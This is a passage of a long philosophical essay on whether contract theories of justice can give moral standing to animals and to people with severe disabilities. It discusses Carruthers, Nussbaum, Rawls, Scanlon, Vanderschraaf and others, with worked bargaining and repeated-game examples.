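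But the agents choose the rule to serve their own interests. A rule could exclude only severely disabled orphans whom nobody loves and whose condition a blood test can identify without borderline cases. That rule would upset no parents and would draw a sharp line. Carruthers could reply that any exception among humans invites people to ask for more, and he may be right, but then the orphans have rights because other people reason badly.

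In *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, his 1994 reply to Carruthers, Boonin-Vail argues that either non-rational humans and animals both have moral standing or neither do. He draws on another argument, from a later chapter of Carruthers's book. Rational agents want one another to be readily sympathetic to suffering, and someone who hurts animals for trivial reasons shows an indifference that may affect how he treats people. The right kind of sympathy is for the animal's own sake. So rational agents would want people to regard animals as mattering in themselves, just as they would want people to regard the senile as having rights. Carruthers calls the belief in animals' standing an "illusion" that is useful in everyday life but that people recognize as such when they reflect on the theory. Boonin-Vail replies that people who reflected in this way would also find the standing of the senile to be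 an illusion, because the rational agents adopted both attitudes for their own benefit.

Carruthers can still argue that the two attitudes differ in strength. Rational agents might choose to grant humans firm rights and animals only a sympathy that yields to serious human needs. This would justify treating the grandfather better than the cat, but it would not show that he has standing of his own while the cat has none.

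### Animals that people love

Boonin-Vail also thinks that Carruthers has to condemn factory farming. The thought of what happens on factory farms distresses some people, and telling them not to think about it doesn't end their distress. Behind the veil of ignorance, a party does not know whether she will be one of these people or someone who slightly prefers meat sauce to tomato sauce. The distress would be worse than giving up meat sauce, so she would choose a rule against factory farming. The same reasoning would not support a ban on private gay sex, because a ban would harm gay people far more than permission would harm those who disapprove. Boonin-Vail concedes that this kind of weighing might condemn other private conduct that most people think harmless, but he regards that as a possible objection to the contract theory itself. That risk also gives Carruthers a reason to exclude such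 distress altogether, though he would then need to explain why distress at a public beating counts.

The argument from character has a similar problem. Carruthers excuses people who work on factory farms because earning a living is not a trivial motive. Boonin-Vail answers that they could usually earn it another way, and that the excuse does not cover a shopper who picks meat lasagne over vegetable lasagne. The shopper may be too tender-hearted to hurt an animal himself, but that does not excuse him, since the same may be true of a man who hires someone to kill his wife.

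Boonin-Vail finds it implausible that people would abuse a rule excluding animals to exclude rational agents, so he does not claim that the slippery slope argument extends to animals. The stability argument extends more easily. Suppose Rosko takes the place of the Mercedes, and the trapped man can get out only by killing him. Some owners would accept this and grieve, while others would find it as intolerable as losing a child. If enough owners felt that way, rules that denied standing to dogs would be unstable in just the way Carruthers describes, though few people feel this way about pigs.

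Other contract theorists accept this dependence on human affection. Garner (2012), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, an article on animals in contract theories of justice, quotes Christopher Morris's argument that no normal parent would cooperate with someone unwilling to give their children genuine standing. Morris admits that some creatures would then lack the standing most people think they have. Cohen likewise concedes that the standing of animals depends on how many people insist on it, "and for which animals". Garner objects that animals' protection then depends on what people happen to want. He adds that the political theorist Brian Barry doubts that human sympathy reaches much beyond companion animals to those used for food or research.

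Carruthers appears to have revised his case since the book. His undated course notes, *Contractualism on animals (1)*, still exclude animals and keep the argument from stability, but they replace the slippery slope with an argument about preserving natural sympathy. Humans naturally sympathise with anything that shares the human form, and a person who learned to set that feeling aside for babies or the old might become a "moral monster", able to set it aside for anyone. He heads the pair "Two successful (?) arguments", and the question mark suggests he was less confident than in 1992.

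According to the notes, people can keep sympathy for humans separate from sympathy for animals, since a butcher can be a good father. Many butchers surely are good fathers, but if killing pigs turned out to make people callous towards their children, the same argument would be a reason to give pigs rights.

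## The case against: Nussbaum and justice for those who do not contribute

Carruthers gives the senile grandfather rights because a rule that covers him suits the people who choose the rules. Nussbaum objects to the whole procedure. She says a theory of justice has to answer both who frames the principles and for whom they frame them. Contract theorists treat these as one question, because they imagine people choosing principles to govern their own dealings with one another. Since choosing principles requires reason, contract theorists end up making reason a condition for being owed justice.

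The idea of justice doesn't require us to merge the question of who chooses the principles with the question of whom they protect. A town council can pass a by-law on nurseries although no infant sits on it, and nobody thinks this weakens the infants' claim to protection. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce, have counted animals since Jeremy Bentham without supposing that animals had to help choose the principle. But a contract theorist who has merged the two questions must bring infants and animals in afterwards, either because the parties protect them out of kindness or because legislators deal with them once the basic principles are in place.

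Nussbaum separates the question of who can be a party to the contract from the question of who has moral standing, a distinction that also matters for an AI's extrapolation base. She overstates her case when she says that contractarians must give both questions the same answer. Jane's deal with Bob gave Rosko standing although Rosko took no part in making it, and Carruthers's rules cover the grandfather. But Rosko has standing because Bob is fond of him, and the grandfather has it because excluding him would be dangerous for other people. Her objection therefore still applies to these theories' reasons for including beings, even when they include the right ones.

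### Sesha and Jamie

Nussbaum tests the theories on two real people. Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, was in her late twenties when Nussbaum described her. She loved music and pretty dresses, and hugged her parents. She had cerebral palsy and severe cognitive disabilities, and would never walk, talk or read. Other people had to wash, dress and feed her, and when she was ill she could not tell them where it hurt.

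The literary critic Michael Bérubé wrote about his son Jamie, who has Down syndrome, when Jamie was three. Jamie had needed a feeding tube as a baby, and therapists were still working on his speech and movement. He liked the Beatles, did an impression of a waiter bringing all his favourite foods, and went to an ordinary preschool. Nussbaum expected him to hold some kind of job but never to repay, in economic terms, the full cost of his care and education, whereas Sesha would never repay any of the cost of hers.

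In his 1980 lectures, which Nussbaum quotes, Rawls calls care for people with unusual and costly needs "a pressing practical question". But he first wants to find fair terms among people who can all cooperate, and hopes to extend them to everyone else later. In *Political Liberalism* he leaves such care to the legislature, which can weigh its cost against the rest of government spending.

Nussbaum thinks this postponement turns a matter of justice into one of charity. The difference matters when money is short. In 1972 a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled for disabled children whom the public schools had excluded. The court said that if the schools lacked funds, the shortage could not fall more heavily on these children than on others. A legislature acting out of charity could have decided that it couldn't afford to educate them that year. Silvers and Stein (2007), in *Disability and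 the Social Contract*, add that productive people might well fund care for disabled relatives, since worry about them interferes with work. But they would then write the rules from their own point of view rather than that of the people receiving the care.

Sesha and Jamie are also less exceptional than they seem. Everyone starts life helpless, and most people who live long enough need similar help again. Nussbaum cites a 1998 U.S. Department of Labor estimate that 22.4 million households, nearly one in four, were caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty. Someone paralysed at twenty may live with a disability for longer than someone born with one. Rawls imagines citizens who cooperate fully over a complete life, so he leaves out a large part of the lives of the people he meant to describe.

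This argument supports care for the old better than it supports care for Sesha. Gauthier can answer that old people paid for their care while they worked, and he says explicitly that people with lifelong disabilities did not. Self-interested adults also have a reason to insure against a stroke, but not against having been born with cerebral palsy.

Leaving dependency out also affects what Rawls's parties distribute. They distribute *primary goods*, things any citizen can be presumed to want, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect. The list omits care, which Eva Kittay proposed adding in *Love's Labor* (1999). Nussbaum shares her aim but doubts that Rawls can simply add an item, because he drew up the list for citizens who are all able to cooperate.

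Kittay is also concerned about the people who do the caring. Most of them are women, and much of their work is unpaid. She admits, with some unease, that the carers employed by families like hers earn little and get little respect. A bargain can make carers' position worse. On the pig farm, Ana got 60 of the 100 because she could have grown barley instead. Suppose she has a daughter like Sesha, and caring for her takes up the hours Ana would need to grow barley. Ana does as much work on the pig farm as before, but now has nothing to fall back on, so under the Nash rule she gets 50, and the 10 she loses goes to Ben.

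### Three separate faults

Nussbaum blames three assumptions, each of which excludes different people. The assumption that the parties are roughly equal in power excludes Hume's weak creatures, even if they are rational and could do useful farm work. The assumption that cooperation must be mutually advantageous excludes a brilliant accountant whose nursing costs more than she earns. If being a person consists in being rational, Sesha has no claim of her own, even if looking after her costs nothing.

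Hobbes and Gauthier rely on the first two assumptions. Nussbaum acknowledges that Scanlon needs neither. But his test depends on reasons for rejecting principles, and Sesha can't give any, so the third problem remains. Nussbaum finds all three in Rawls, who took rough equality from Hume and his picture of the citizen from Kant. She also criticizes Rawls alone for measuring how well off people are by income and wealth. The economist Amartya Sen had pointed out that two people with equal incomes are not equally well off if one has to spend much of hers on getting around.

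One remedy is to thicken the veil of ignorance so that the parties don't know whether they are disabled either, but Nussbaum thinks Rawls is right to refuse this, given his starting assumptions. If he accepted it, he would lose his simple way of identifying the worst-off, which he needs because he permits only those inequalities that benefit them. He would also have to explain why people seeking gains from cooperation would include, from the outset, others who are likely to take out more than they put in. She concludes that he should have started from different assumptions.

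### The choice of scheme

Even if contribution is the right test, who can contribute depends partly on how other people have arranged things. Nussbaum observes that no office has steps so high that only giants could climb them. Builders accommodate common limitations but neglect rare ones. Most people rely on cars and buses, and nobody calls them unproductive because they can't walk twenty miles to work.

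The philosopher Allen Buchanan made the general argument in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). Who is able to cooperate depends on which scheme of cooperation people adopt. If justice is owed only to contributors, it is therefore impossible to know who is owed it until people have chosen a scheme. Because that choice helps to determine who can contribute, it is itself a question of justice.

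In the discussion of Gauthier, A, B and C produced 2, 4 and 1 alone. A and B produced 12 together, and C could add nothing. Suppose C uses a wheelchair and the workshop is up a flight of stairs. All three could work in a ground-floor workshop, and they would have 16 in total after paying the extra rent.

If they choose the workshop together, they start from what each produces alone. Cooperation then yields a surplus of 9, and the Nash rule gives each of them a gain of 3, so A gets 5, B gets 7 and C gets 4. But if A and B have already set up shop upstairs, they start from 5 and 7. The three then have 13 in total before the move, which adds only 3, so each gains 1. Now A gets 6, B gets 8 and C gets 2. C is equally capable in both cases, but she gets half as much in the second because A and B chose the upstairs workshop before she had a say.

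This doesn't force a contractarian to include everybody. If only a lift would do, and paying for it left the three with 12 instead of the 13 they have with the stairs, no division could leave all of them better off. Gauthier could then say that he had considered C's case fairly and found that she adds nothing. Nussbaum concedes that full access will usually cost more than it brings in. Silvers and Stein are more optimistic, and suggest that most adjustments cost very little. If so, contractarians have excluded many people who would pass their test in a more accessible building. But no building would make Sesha productive, so her claim to justice cannot depend on what she contributes.

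### Dignity and capabilities

Nussbaum bases that claim on dignity. Kant thought that human beings have dignity because they can reason, and that their animal side has none. Nussbaum answers that human dignity is the dignity of an animal that is born helpless, falls ill and grows old. On her view, needing care is therefore part of a dignified life, and Sesha has a claim to support because of her needs. Nussbaum also holds that people cooperate for many reasons, including love of others and of justice, so they can owe one another something even when they don't expect to benefit.

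Her *capabilities approach* spells out what this claim covers. A capability is something that a person is actually able to do or to be. Nussbaum lists ten:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason
- affiliation with others
- living in relation to animals and nature
- play
- control over one's surroundings

Nussbaum holds that justice requires a society to bring every citizen up to a threshold on each of the ten capabilities. Stark (2009) explains in *Respecting Human Dignity* that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so a government that locks people up can't compensate them with a beautiful garden. Walker (2008) notes in *Review of Frontiers of Justice* that the theory is only partial and does not address inequalities above the threshold.

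Nussbaum uses the same list of ten capabilities for Sesha as for everyone else, although Sesha will never reach some of the thresholds. A lower standard would make it too easy to stop looking for obstacles that other people could remove. Good care supports all ten capabilities, so it isn't a separate item on the list. For Sesha it means medicine and clean clothes, but also music and company. When she can't make a choice herself, a guardian has to act for her.

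The approach extends to animals more easily than a contract does, because it doesn't require us to imagine bargaining with them. In *The Moral Status of Animals* (2006), Nussbaum treats sentience as the minimum condition for moral status, and asks whether a creature can flourish as a member of its own species. A chimpanzee can flourish without learning sign language, but a child with Down syndrome whom schools turn away lacks something needed to flourish. Animals can also be wronged without feeling pain. A horse kept comfortable but immobile for life would miss most of what makes a horse's life good, even if it were unaware of the loss.

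Nussbaum wants laws against confining and ill-treating animals raised for meat, so she would forbid the pig farm's crowded sheds whatever Ben felt about them. In the lectures she was less sure about painlessly killing an animal that had lived a healthy, free-ranging life, and doubted that justice required a complete ban. In her later book *Justice for Animals* (2023), she treats injustice as wrongfully thwarting a creature's efforts to live its own kind of life. She calls for a separate list of capabilities for each species, and for legal standing so that people can go to court on an animal's behalf.

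Walker doubts that the chapter on animals in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the book that developed from the lectures, is consistent. Nussbaum refuses to add up the good of different lives, yet allows some medical experiments on animals while calling them tragic. She says that complex animals should decide important matters for themselves, but would stop predators from hurting their prey, even in the wild. Pigs may still have a claim to justice despite these conflicts, but recognizing a claim does little to determine what should happen when it competes with another. Bargaining theories avoid many such conflicts, but only by excluding one side's claims.

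### How well do the replies succeed?

Stark lists the Rawls scholar Samuel Freeman among those who deny that Rawls's theory leaves people like Sesha with no claim to justice, or only a derivative one. Their view has considerable support in Rawls's work. In *Political Liberalism* he distinguished reciprocity from mutual advantage, and he never tried to derive fairness from self-interest as Gauthier did. He also recognised natural duties, such as the duty to help people in need, which do not depend on what those people have contributed. If legislators fund Sesha's care because they have such a duty, it isn't charity, even though they deal with it at a later stage, so Nussbaum's word is too harsh. But Rawls says that natural duties hold between people as equal moral persons, and Sesha lacks the capacities that define a moral person for him. The defence therefore needs to extend these duties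 to people like her, which Rawls never did.

Richardson (2006), in *Rawlsian social-contract theory and the severely disabled*, tries to supply it. He sets up three versions of the initial choice, each leading to principles that cover people at every level of disability, instead of disputing Nussbaum's reading of Rawls point by point. One set of principles extends Rawls's own, another comes close to Nussbaum's, and the third is a hybrid. He admits that Rawls didn't intend the initial choice to be used this way, but argues that reciprocity is not an essential commitment of Rawls's mature theory.

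If Richardson is right, Nussbaum is wrong to think that Rawls's kind of contract can't deal with severe disability. But a theorist who can choose among three descriptions of the contract, each leading to different principles, still needs a reason to prefer one. Anyone who prefers a version because it covers Sesha must already believe that she is owed something. Richardson's contract can help people work out what that belief commits them to, but it is no longer the source of Sesha's claim. His reply also doesn't defend mutual advantage, which is Nussbaum's main target.

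Critics can also question how Nussbaum describes disability. She calls the life of a child with a severe mental disability tragic, and says it lacks a harmony that a chimpanzee's life may have. Silvers and Stein point out that most accommodations are needed only because of how people have organised their surroundings. Nussbaum makes much the same point about wheelchairs and stairs, but she applies it less consistently to cognitive disability, where some of what she finds tragic may come from isolation. In *Equality, freedom, and/or justice for all*, Jamie's father endorses her critique of the contract tradition but notes that her emphasis on guardians challenges disability studies, which tends to stress self-representation. Sesha needs somebody to speak for her, whereas Jamie might need help speaking for himself. These objections are reasons to apply the list differently, but they don't affect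 the argument about the two questions.

Gauthier would complain that Nussbaum assumes the morality that a contract was supposed to justify, since his sceptic has no reason to accept her appeal to human dignity. The complaint is fair, but it does little to weaken her position unless Gauthier's own answer to the sceptic works, and even if it does, it gives the sceptic no reason to care about Sesha. Rawls cannot make the same complaint, because he too begins with ideas of fairness.

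The Nation's *In Theory*, a review of the book, criticises a method that Nussbaum and Rawls share. Both use *reflective equilibrium*, which means adjusting principles and considered judgements until they fit together. The reviewer objects that this can only organise beliefs people already hold, whereas Bentham appealed to the suffering of animals, a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it. The reviewer underrates the method, since people who make their beliefs consistent may have to give some of them up, as those who object to cruelty but buy factory-farmed pork may find. But Nussbaum does depend on readers who share her starting judgements about dignity, and Walker argues that such agreement is a historical achievement rather than something everyone finds obvious.

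Stark's own objection is that Nussbaum neglects what society owes to people who can reason. Governments coerce them, so they are entitled to a justification, and a contract provides one by showing which principles they have reason to accept. Nussbaum relies on an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies all support the list. But Stark argues that only people who can weigh reasons can join such a consensus, so it leaves Sesha out just as a contract does. If others endorse the list on her behalf, they act as her trustees. Nussbaum had rejected trustees in a contract because people like Sesha would then count only because somebody else cares about them.

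Nussbaum can reply that in a contract Sesha has no claim until the parties choose a principle that covers her, whereas on Nussbaum's view Sesha already has the claim, and the consensus shows only that people who disagree about much else could live with laws that respect it. But this makes Stark's demand for justification harder to meet, because a taxpayer who doubts that Sesha has any such claim still has to pay for her care. Nussbaum can remind him that he was once helpless and may be again, which gives him a reason to fund the kind of care he might need himself, but she can justify the rest only by persuading him that Sesha matters.

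## Attempts to bring the excluded into the contract

Nussbaum gave up the contract to cover Sesha. Other philosophers have tried to keep it by changing one of its parts: what the parties know, whom they speak for, what counts as a contribution, how often people deal with one another, or whether a party may bargain on behalf of someone she loves. Such a change has to bring in the right beings, and the reason for it has to come from the theory itself, which was not true of Richardson's three versions.

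### Hiding species from the parties

Even behind the veil of ignorance, Rawls's parties know that they are human and rational. Tom Regan, a philosopher who defended animal rights, thought that Rawls begged the question against animals by letting the parties keep this knowledge. A party who might turn out to be one of Ana and Ben's pigs would not accept the crowded sheds for an extra 10 in income.

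The philosopher Mark Rowlands used Rawls's own premises to support the change. Rawls hides the parties' talents and social positions from them because nobody deserves these. Nobody deserves to have been born rational either, so Rowlands argued that the parties should not know whether they will be rational. This thicker veil protects infants, Sesha, the senile grandfather, pigs and wild deer.

In *Contractualism and Animals*, Carruthers first objects that Regan misreads Rawls. Regan writes as if disembodied souls were waiting to find out what they will be, whereas Rawls only wants people to set aside certain knowledge when they reason about principles. But Carruthers admits that this doesn't defeat the proposal. Someone who can set aside her knowledge that she is a woman can presumably also set aside her knowledge that she is human, or even that she is rational.

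Carruthers's main reply is that if the veil is thickened so that the parties might be pigs, the theory can no longer explain where moral ideas come from or why we should care about them. The theory holds that human beings construct morality so that they can live together, which is also why they care about it. In Rawls's version, they want a peaceful community under modern conditions. In Carruthers's own version, they have an innate wish to justify their actions on terms that others could freely accept. This wish evolved because it helped the species survive.

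This reply is less decisive than Carruthers thinks. A practice can extend beyond the purpose that gave rise to it, and people who learned to justify themselves to their neighbours may start to ask whether they can justify what they do to pigs. Carruthers answers that no one could require this extension, because there is no moral standpoint outside the contract. But his account of morality's origin excludes the senile grandfather as well as the pig, so he needed separate arguments about slippery slopes and stability to include the grandfather.

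Carruthers is willing to adjust the veil of ignorance so that the parties know they will want a healthy and pleasant environment. He thinks they would then agree on strong environmental rules. Those rules might save a forest and the deer in it, but only for the sake of the people who want the forest.

The thicker veil also has a practical difficulty. If each party is equally likely to be any animal that can suffer, she is very unlikely to be human, so she should choose rules that suit fish or perhaps insects. If she considers only the worst position she might occupy, roughly as Rawls's parties do, she may think first of a mouse in the jaws of a cat. Principles that humans could live by require some further limit on whom a party might be, and Rowlands's point about desert doesn't provide one.

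### Appointing trustees

Scanlon's test depends on which principles people could reasonably reject, and neither a pig nor a six-month-old baby can reject a principle. Scanlon considered whether a trustee could object on such a being's behalf, though he did not firmly adopt this idea for animals. He thought it made sense only for a being with a point of view, for whom things can go better or worse.

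A trustee for the pigs would say that the sheds ruin their entire lives, while the yards would leave Ana and Ben each only 5 worse off. Since Scanlon's test compares burdens, the pigs would have a very strong case. The trustee can argue from the pigs' interests without working out what they would want on reflection, which an AI that extrapolated animals' own wishes would have to do.

Carruthers attacks a similar proposal, in which some of Rawls's parties speak for animals behind the veil, much as a lawyer might represent a dead man's dog in a dispute over the will. Nobody behind the veil has any moral beliefs yet, so the representatives would have no reason to settle for less than equal rights for animals, which Carruthers finds too extreme. He also asks why plants, mountains and ancient buildings shouldn't have representatives too. His main objection is that the proposal is arbitrary. Rational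 agents can choose rules for their dealings with one another without these representatives, and the theorist adds them only to get the result they want. Morality would then be whatever people would agree on if they already believed that animals matter.

Scanlon's condition excludes the mountains because they have no point of view. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. *Disability and Contractual Expectations* (Beaudry, 2021) surveys attempts to include people with severe intellectual disabilities and describes one possible answer, which Beaudry links to the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. When rational people make rules, they treat the satisfaction of their own needs as valuable. Sesha and some animals share many of these needs, such as the need to avoid pain, so rules that protect the needs should cover everyone who has them.

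This would give the theorist an independent reason to appoint a trustee. Beaudry accepts that a Kantian can value such beings for their own sake, but he objects that the argument doesn't settle which rights they have or how much weight those rights carry against other people's. The argument also makes the contract less important, because if Sesha's pain counts because it is the same kind of thing as everybody else's, it would count whether or not anyone had agreed to anything.

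### Stark's later stage

Stark proposes a smaller change to Rawls's theory. In *Contractarianism and cooperation* (2009), Stark first argues that Rawls never needed Hume's condition of rough equality. Rawls's parties don't know how talented they are, so their choice of principles can't depend on whether people are equally able. On Stark's reading, people have claims to justice because they are persons, whatever their power.

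Stark thinks Rawls's later assumption that all citizens cooperate fully is useful because it limits his rules for sharing income to the people who produce it. This preserves the link between giving and receiving that she considers part of our ordinary idea of justice. A man who could work but lives off his neighbours breaks that link, but Sesha doesn't, because she could never have worked. Stark therefore treats Sesha's share as a separate question.

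Stark had suggested an answer to that question in 2007. Rawls's parties first choose principles of justice, and delegates who know more about their society then write a constitution. Stark would keep the assumption of full cooperation at the first stage and drop it at the second, where the delegates would guarantee a minimum for people who can't work. Rawls had left their care to the legislature. A constitutional guarantee would give Sesha more security, since legislators could not simply cut her care in a bad year.

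Beaudry objects that Rawls's framework allows a principle based on need but offers no argument for one. He thinks such a principle actually rests on benevolence or a duty of care. Stark can answer that she bases claims on personhood from the start, so she doesn't have to derive them from cooperation. But Sesha may lack the capacities that define a person for Rawls, so Stark needs a wider idea of a person, which the contract does not provide. Her proposal gives a pig no claims unless she widens that idea much further.

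### Counting more things as contributions

These repairs are of little use to Gauthier, whose bargainers know who they are and represent only themselves. He needs evidence that including disabled people benefits the other bargainers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Lawrence Becker's argument that it usually does. Many disabled people already contribute, and others would if somebody paid for equipment or training, so the rest of society gains by paying for it and asking for contributions in return. Their carers would also be parties to the contract. For people who could never contribute, Becker proposes a mutual insurance scheme that gives a decent standard of care to anyone who needs it.

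But healthy people have no selfish reason to insure those who are already disabled. Suppose that 100 healthy people each have a 1 in 100 chance of becoming severely disabled, and that care costs 50 per disabled person. If they insure only one another, they can expect one claim, and each pays a premium of 0.5. If they also cover a woman who has been disabled since birth and can't pay, they can expect two claims, and the premium doubles to 1, so each of the 100 would be better off if she were excluded.

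The parties might all accept the higher premium if nobody knew who was disabled, but then they would be behind a veil of ignorance. A contractualist could say that nobody could reasonably reject equal premiums, but as the encyclopedia points out, he would then have to explain why the same argument doesn't require people to insure one another against every kind of bad luck.

In *Justice through Trust* (2005), Silvers and Francis reject the idea that making a contract means bargaining. They trace this idea to nineteenth-century contract law, which required each side to receive something in exchange. An older, broader understanding of contract let people bind themselves for other reasons, including concern for someone else. Silvers and Francis see the social contract as a way of building trust, and they argue that people who can't bargain can still trust and help others to trust.

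On this view, Sesha contributes by trusting the people who wash and feed her. She can't reward them for good care or punish them for neglect, so anyone who sees them treat her well has reason to think they can be trusted when they have nothing to gain. Cooperation is easier when people trust one another in this way. The whole community benefits, so Sesha doesn't have to give each carer something in return.

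Silvers and Francis also warn against reducing justice to the sharing of resources. They cite *Tennessee v. Lane*, a 2004 Supreme Court case about courtrooms that disabled people could not reach. Officials jailed one wheelchair user who failed to crawl back up the stairs after a recess, while others stood by laughing. A larger income would not have undone that injustice, because he needed access to the institution that settles disputes.

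Beaudry considers this the best contractarian case for people with severe intellectual disabilities, but he thinks it may conflate two kinds of trust. Trading partners need only be able to predict one another. Beaudry says he trusts, in this sense, that somebody would take a purse left on a busy metro platform. Sesha's trust in her mother also includes the belief that her mother cares about her interests. Silvers and Francis need to show that this second kind of trust produces the first, or that the two overlap.

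Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, doubts that the benefit would outweigh the cost. People without disabilities can make a community more trusting too, and some disabled people are no more trusting or cheerful than anyone else. The argument may also apply more widely than its defenders intend, since Bob's dog Rosko trusts him, and people judge a man by how he treats his dog. Silvers and Francis could reply that a party to a contract must be able to choose, in some broad sense, but it is not obvious that Sesha chooses to trust her carers in a way that Rosko doesn't.

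Other writers count obeying the law as a contribution. Eriksson replies that this won't help someone too disabled to do much harm, since selfish people have no reason to reward that person's restraint. Eriksson also doesn't think love is an adequate contribution. If a disabled man's food depended on making his provider feel loved, he would have to be affectionate even if the provider mistreated him.

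Beaudry considers the suggestion that severely disabled people create jobs for carers. He answers that a selfish society has no reason to prefer care work to making yoga mats if both create the same number of jobs. Someone who says care is more worthwhile is probably right, but has already assumed that the people receiving it matter.

### Repeated dealings

Peter Vanderschraaf still assumes that agents are self-interested, as contractarians do, but he changes the game they play. He understands mutual advantage to require that people who contribute receive a share and that people who refuse to contribute don't. This leaves open what happens to people who are unable to contribute. Most contractarians assume that only contributors receive anything, but Vanderschraaf drops that assumption.

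He published his model in 2011 and returned to it in his book *Strategic Justice*. As Eriksson describes the later version, members of a community meet in pairs over repeated rounds, with no fixed end. In each pair, chance makes one member the provider, who has a good to divide, and the other the recipient. If an active recipient rejects the provider's offer, neither gets anything. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider decides how much to give. People who are sometimes inactive represent the sick and the very young, and people who are always inactive represent those with permanent and severe disabilities.

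Under the strategy, a person becomes guilty by offering less than half to someone innocent. A provider offers half to an innocent recipient, whether active or not, and nothing to a guilty one. An active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and rejects every offer from a guilty one. A permanently inactive person never makes an offer, so she stays innocent.

A provider who gives nothing to an inactive recipient gains half a good, but later providers then give her nothing and active recipients reject her offers. Since everyone is inactive some of the time, everyone does better when providers always share than when they share only with active recipients. Vanderschraaf considers someone who meets only inactive recipients whenever she is a provider. She still gains from the rule of sharing with everyone if she is inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

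The threat of punishment works only if people care enough about later rounds. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, uses a simpler game that makes this condition easier to calculate. The game is based on collections in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, when workers gave money to a colleague too ill to work. In each period, one randomly chosen member of the group is sick and the others decide whether to contribute.

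In Sugden's game, everyone starts in good standing. The rule is to contribute if the sick member is in good standing, and not otherwise. Anyone who fails to make a required contribution loses good standing until they next make one. Sugden adds a few vulnerable members who can fall sick but can never contribute. The others always treat them as in good standing. He says the rule sustains itself if there are not too many vulnerable members and the game is not too likely to end.

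Suppose a group has ten members, nine who can contribute and one, Vera, who can't. Each contribution lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the sick person's by 3, so when one of the nine is sick, they receive 24 from the other eight. After each period the game continues with probability δ.

Suppose one of the nine, Tom, withholds a contribution and then goes back to following the rule. He saves 1. If someone else is sick in the next period, he contributes as he would have done anyway, regains his good standing and loses nothing. But there is a 1 in 10 chance that he is the one who falls sick. He then gets nothing instead of 24, and he is still in bad standing for the period after that. His expected loss L is

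L = δ × 1/10 × (24 + L)

which gives L = 24δ/(10 − δ). Withholding doesn't pay if L is at least 1, and this is true when δ is 0.4 or more. Tom therefore does best to contribute if the game has at least a 40 per cent chance of continuing. Impatience has the same effect as a game that may end. If the game were certain to continue but Tom cared less about each period than about the one before it, δ would be the weight he gave to the next period relative to the present one, and he would need a weight of at least 0.4.

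Tom gains as much by helping Vera as by helping someone who will help him next week, because he would lose his good standing if he refused either of them. So as long as the others follow the rule, it is in his interest to help a person who will never help him.

Each of the nine also does better than with no collections. On average, Tom receives 24 × 1/10 = 2.4 per period and pays 1 × 9/10 = 0.9, for a gain of 1.5. The gain depends on how many members can contribute. If six of the ten were like Vera, the other four would only break even.

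Now suppose the nine follow the same rule among themselves but never help Vera. Tom still receives 2.4 on average but pays only 0.8, so his gain rises to 1.6. This rule also sustains itself when δ is 0.4. Both rules are better for Tom than having no collections, and he prefers the one that leaves Vera out.

In Vanderschraaf's model, able people do better by sharing with all inactive people than by sharing with none. Eriksson objects that they would do better still by sharing with everyone except the permanently inactive, whom they can usually identify. He adds that punishment can sustain almost any rule, and that Vanderschraaf doesn't explain why selfish people would set up a system that punishes those who neglect Vera. If Vanderschraaf includes her because leaving her out seems unjust, he has brought in a moral assumption from outside, which is what he accuses Gauthier of doing.

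Sugden agrees that the able members' relationship with Vera isn't mutually advantageous, since two selfish people would never start such an arrangement if one of them could give nothing. He thinks people could still come to include her once the scheme existed. They might move easily from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can", or they might find it inhumane to turn her away. After that, they would follow the rule out of self-interest. Sugden doesn't think it matters whether we call the resulting duty a duty of justice or of humanity.

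Vanderschraaf's story is plausible. With repetition, self-interest can keep a rule of helping Vera going, but the able members need some other motive to choose that rule in the first place. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the charge that a mutual-advantage theory can't protect vulnerable people from the charge that it doesn't guarantee their protection. Vanderschraaf's example answers the first charge, because one working example is enough for that, but it doesn't answer the second.

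Vanderschraaf worried that his theory might include too much. Without the requirement to contribute, a convention could also cover embryos and some animals. The nine workers could treat Rosko as always in good standing, as they treat Vera. They could do the same for pigs, but there are far more farm animals than people, and the able members may lose more by helping so many beings who can't contribute than they gain from the scheme.

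### Standing through someone who cares

Bob got moral standing for the dog Rosko without any convention, by refusing to deal with Jane unless she accepted duties to Rosko. Cohen (2008) calls this secondary moral standing in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*. A being has primary standing if it can itself agree to mutual restraint, and secondary standing if the parties to such an agreement give it standing. Cohen thinks infants can get direct moral consideration in the same way. Secondary standing is still direct, unlike the protection Carruthers allowed animals.

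On Cohen's account, the degree of secondary standing varies with how many people have the duty, which of the animal's interests they have to consider, and how easily other reasons override the duty. He expects the parties to favour humans and to discount the welfare of at least some animals. Perhaps people owe nothing to Gila monsters, for example, but they might still forbid killing them for no reason, because their saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes.

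Bob has to give up part of his share to secure standing for Rosko, the dog. Suppose that he and Jane can gain 20 by cooperating, and would take 10 each if the contract left Rosko out. Duties to Rosko would burden Jane by the equivalent of 4, but Bob values them at 6. Under the Nash rule, they agree to the duties, and Jane takes 15 of the 20 while Bob takes 5. Jane's net gain is 15 minus 4, or 11, and Bob's is 5 plus 6, also 11. If Bob valued the duties at only 3, they would leave them out, however much Rosko needed them.

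Gauthier could not use this repair while he assumed that bargainers take no interest in one another or anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Donald Hubin that gives Cohen some support. Real people care about others, and they may refuse to keep a bargain that ignores that concern. But a theory that relies on affection no longer guarantees Rosko protection from people who feel none, unless they need something from someone who does.

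The philosopher Julia Tanner objected in 2013 that standing of this kind depends on what the parties care about. They may protect only some kinds of animals, and only when this doesn't interfere with their other interests. Eriksson makes a similar point about disabled people. Most parents love their disabled children, but parents usually die first, and not everyone finds a partner or friend who will take their place. Beaudry adds that secondary standing reduces a disabled person's worth to somebody else's preference.

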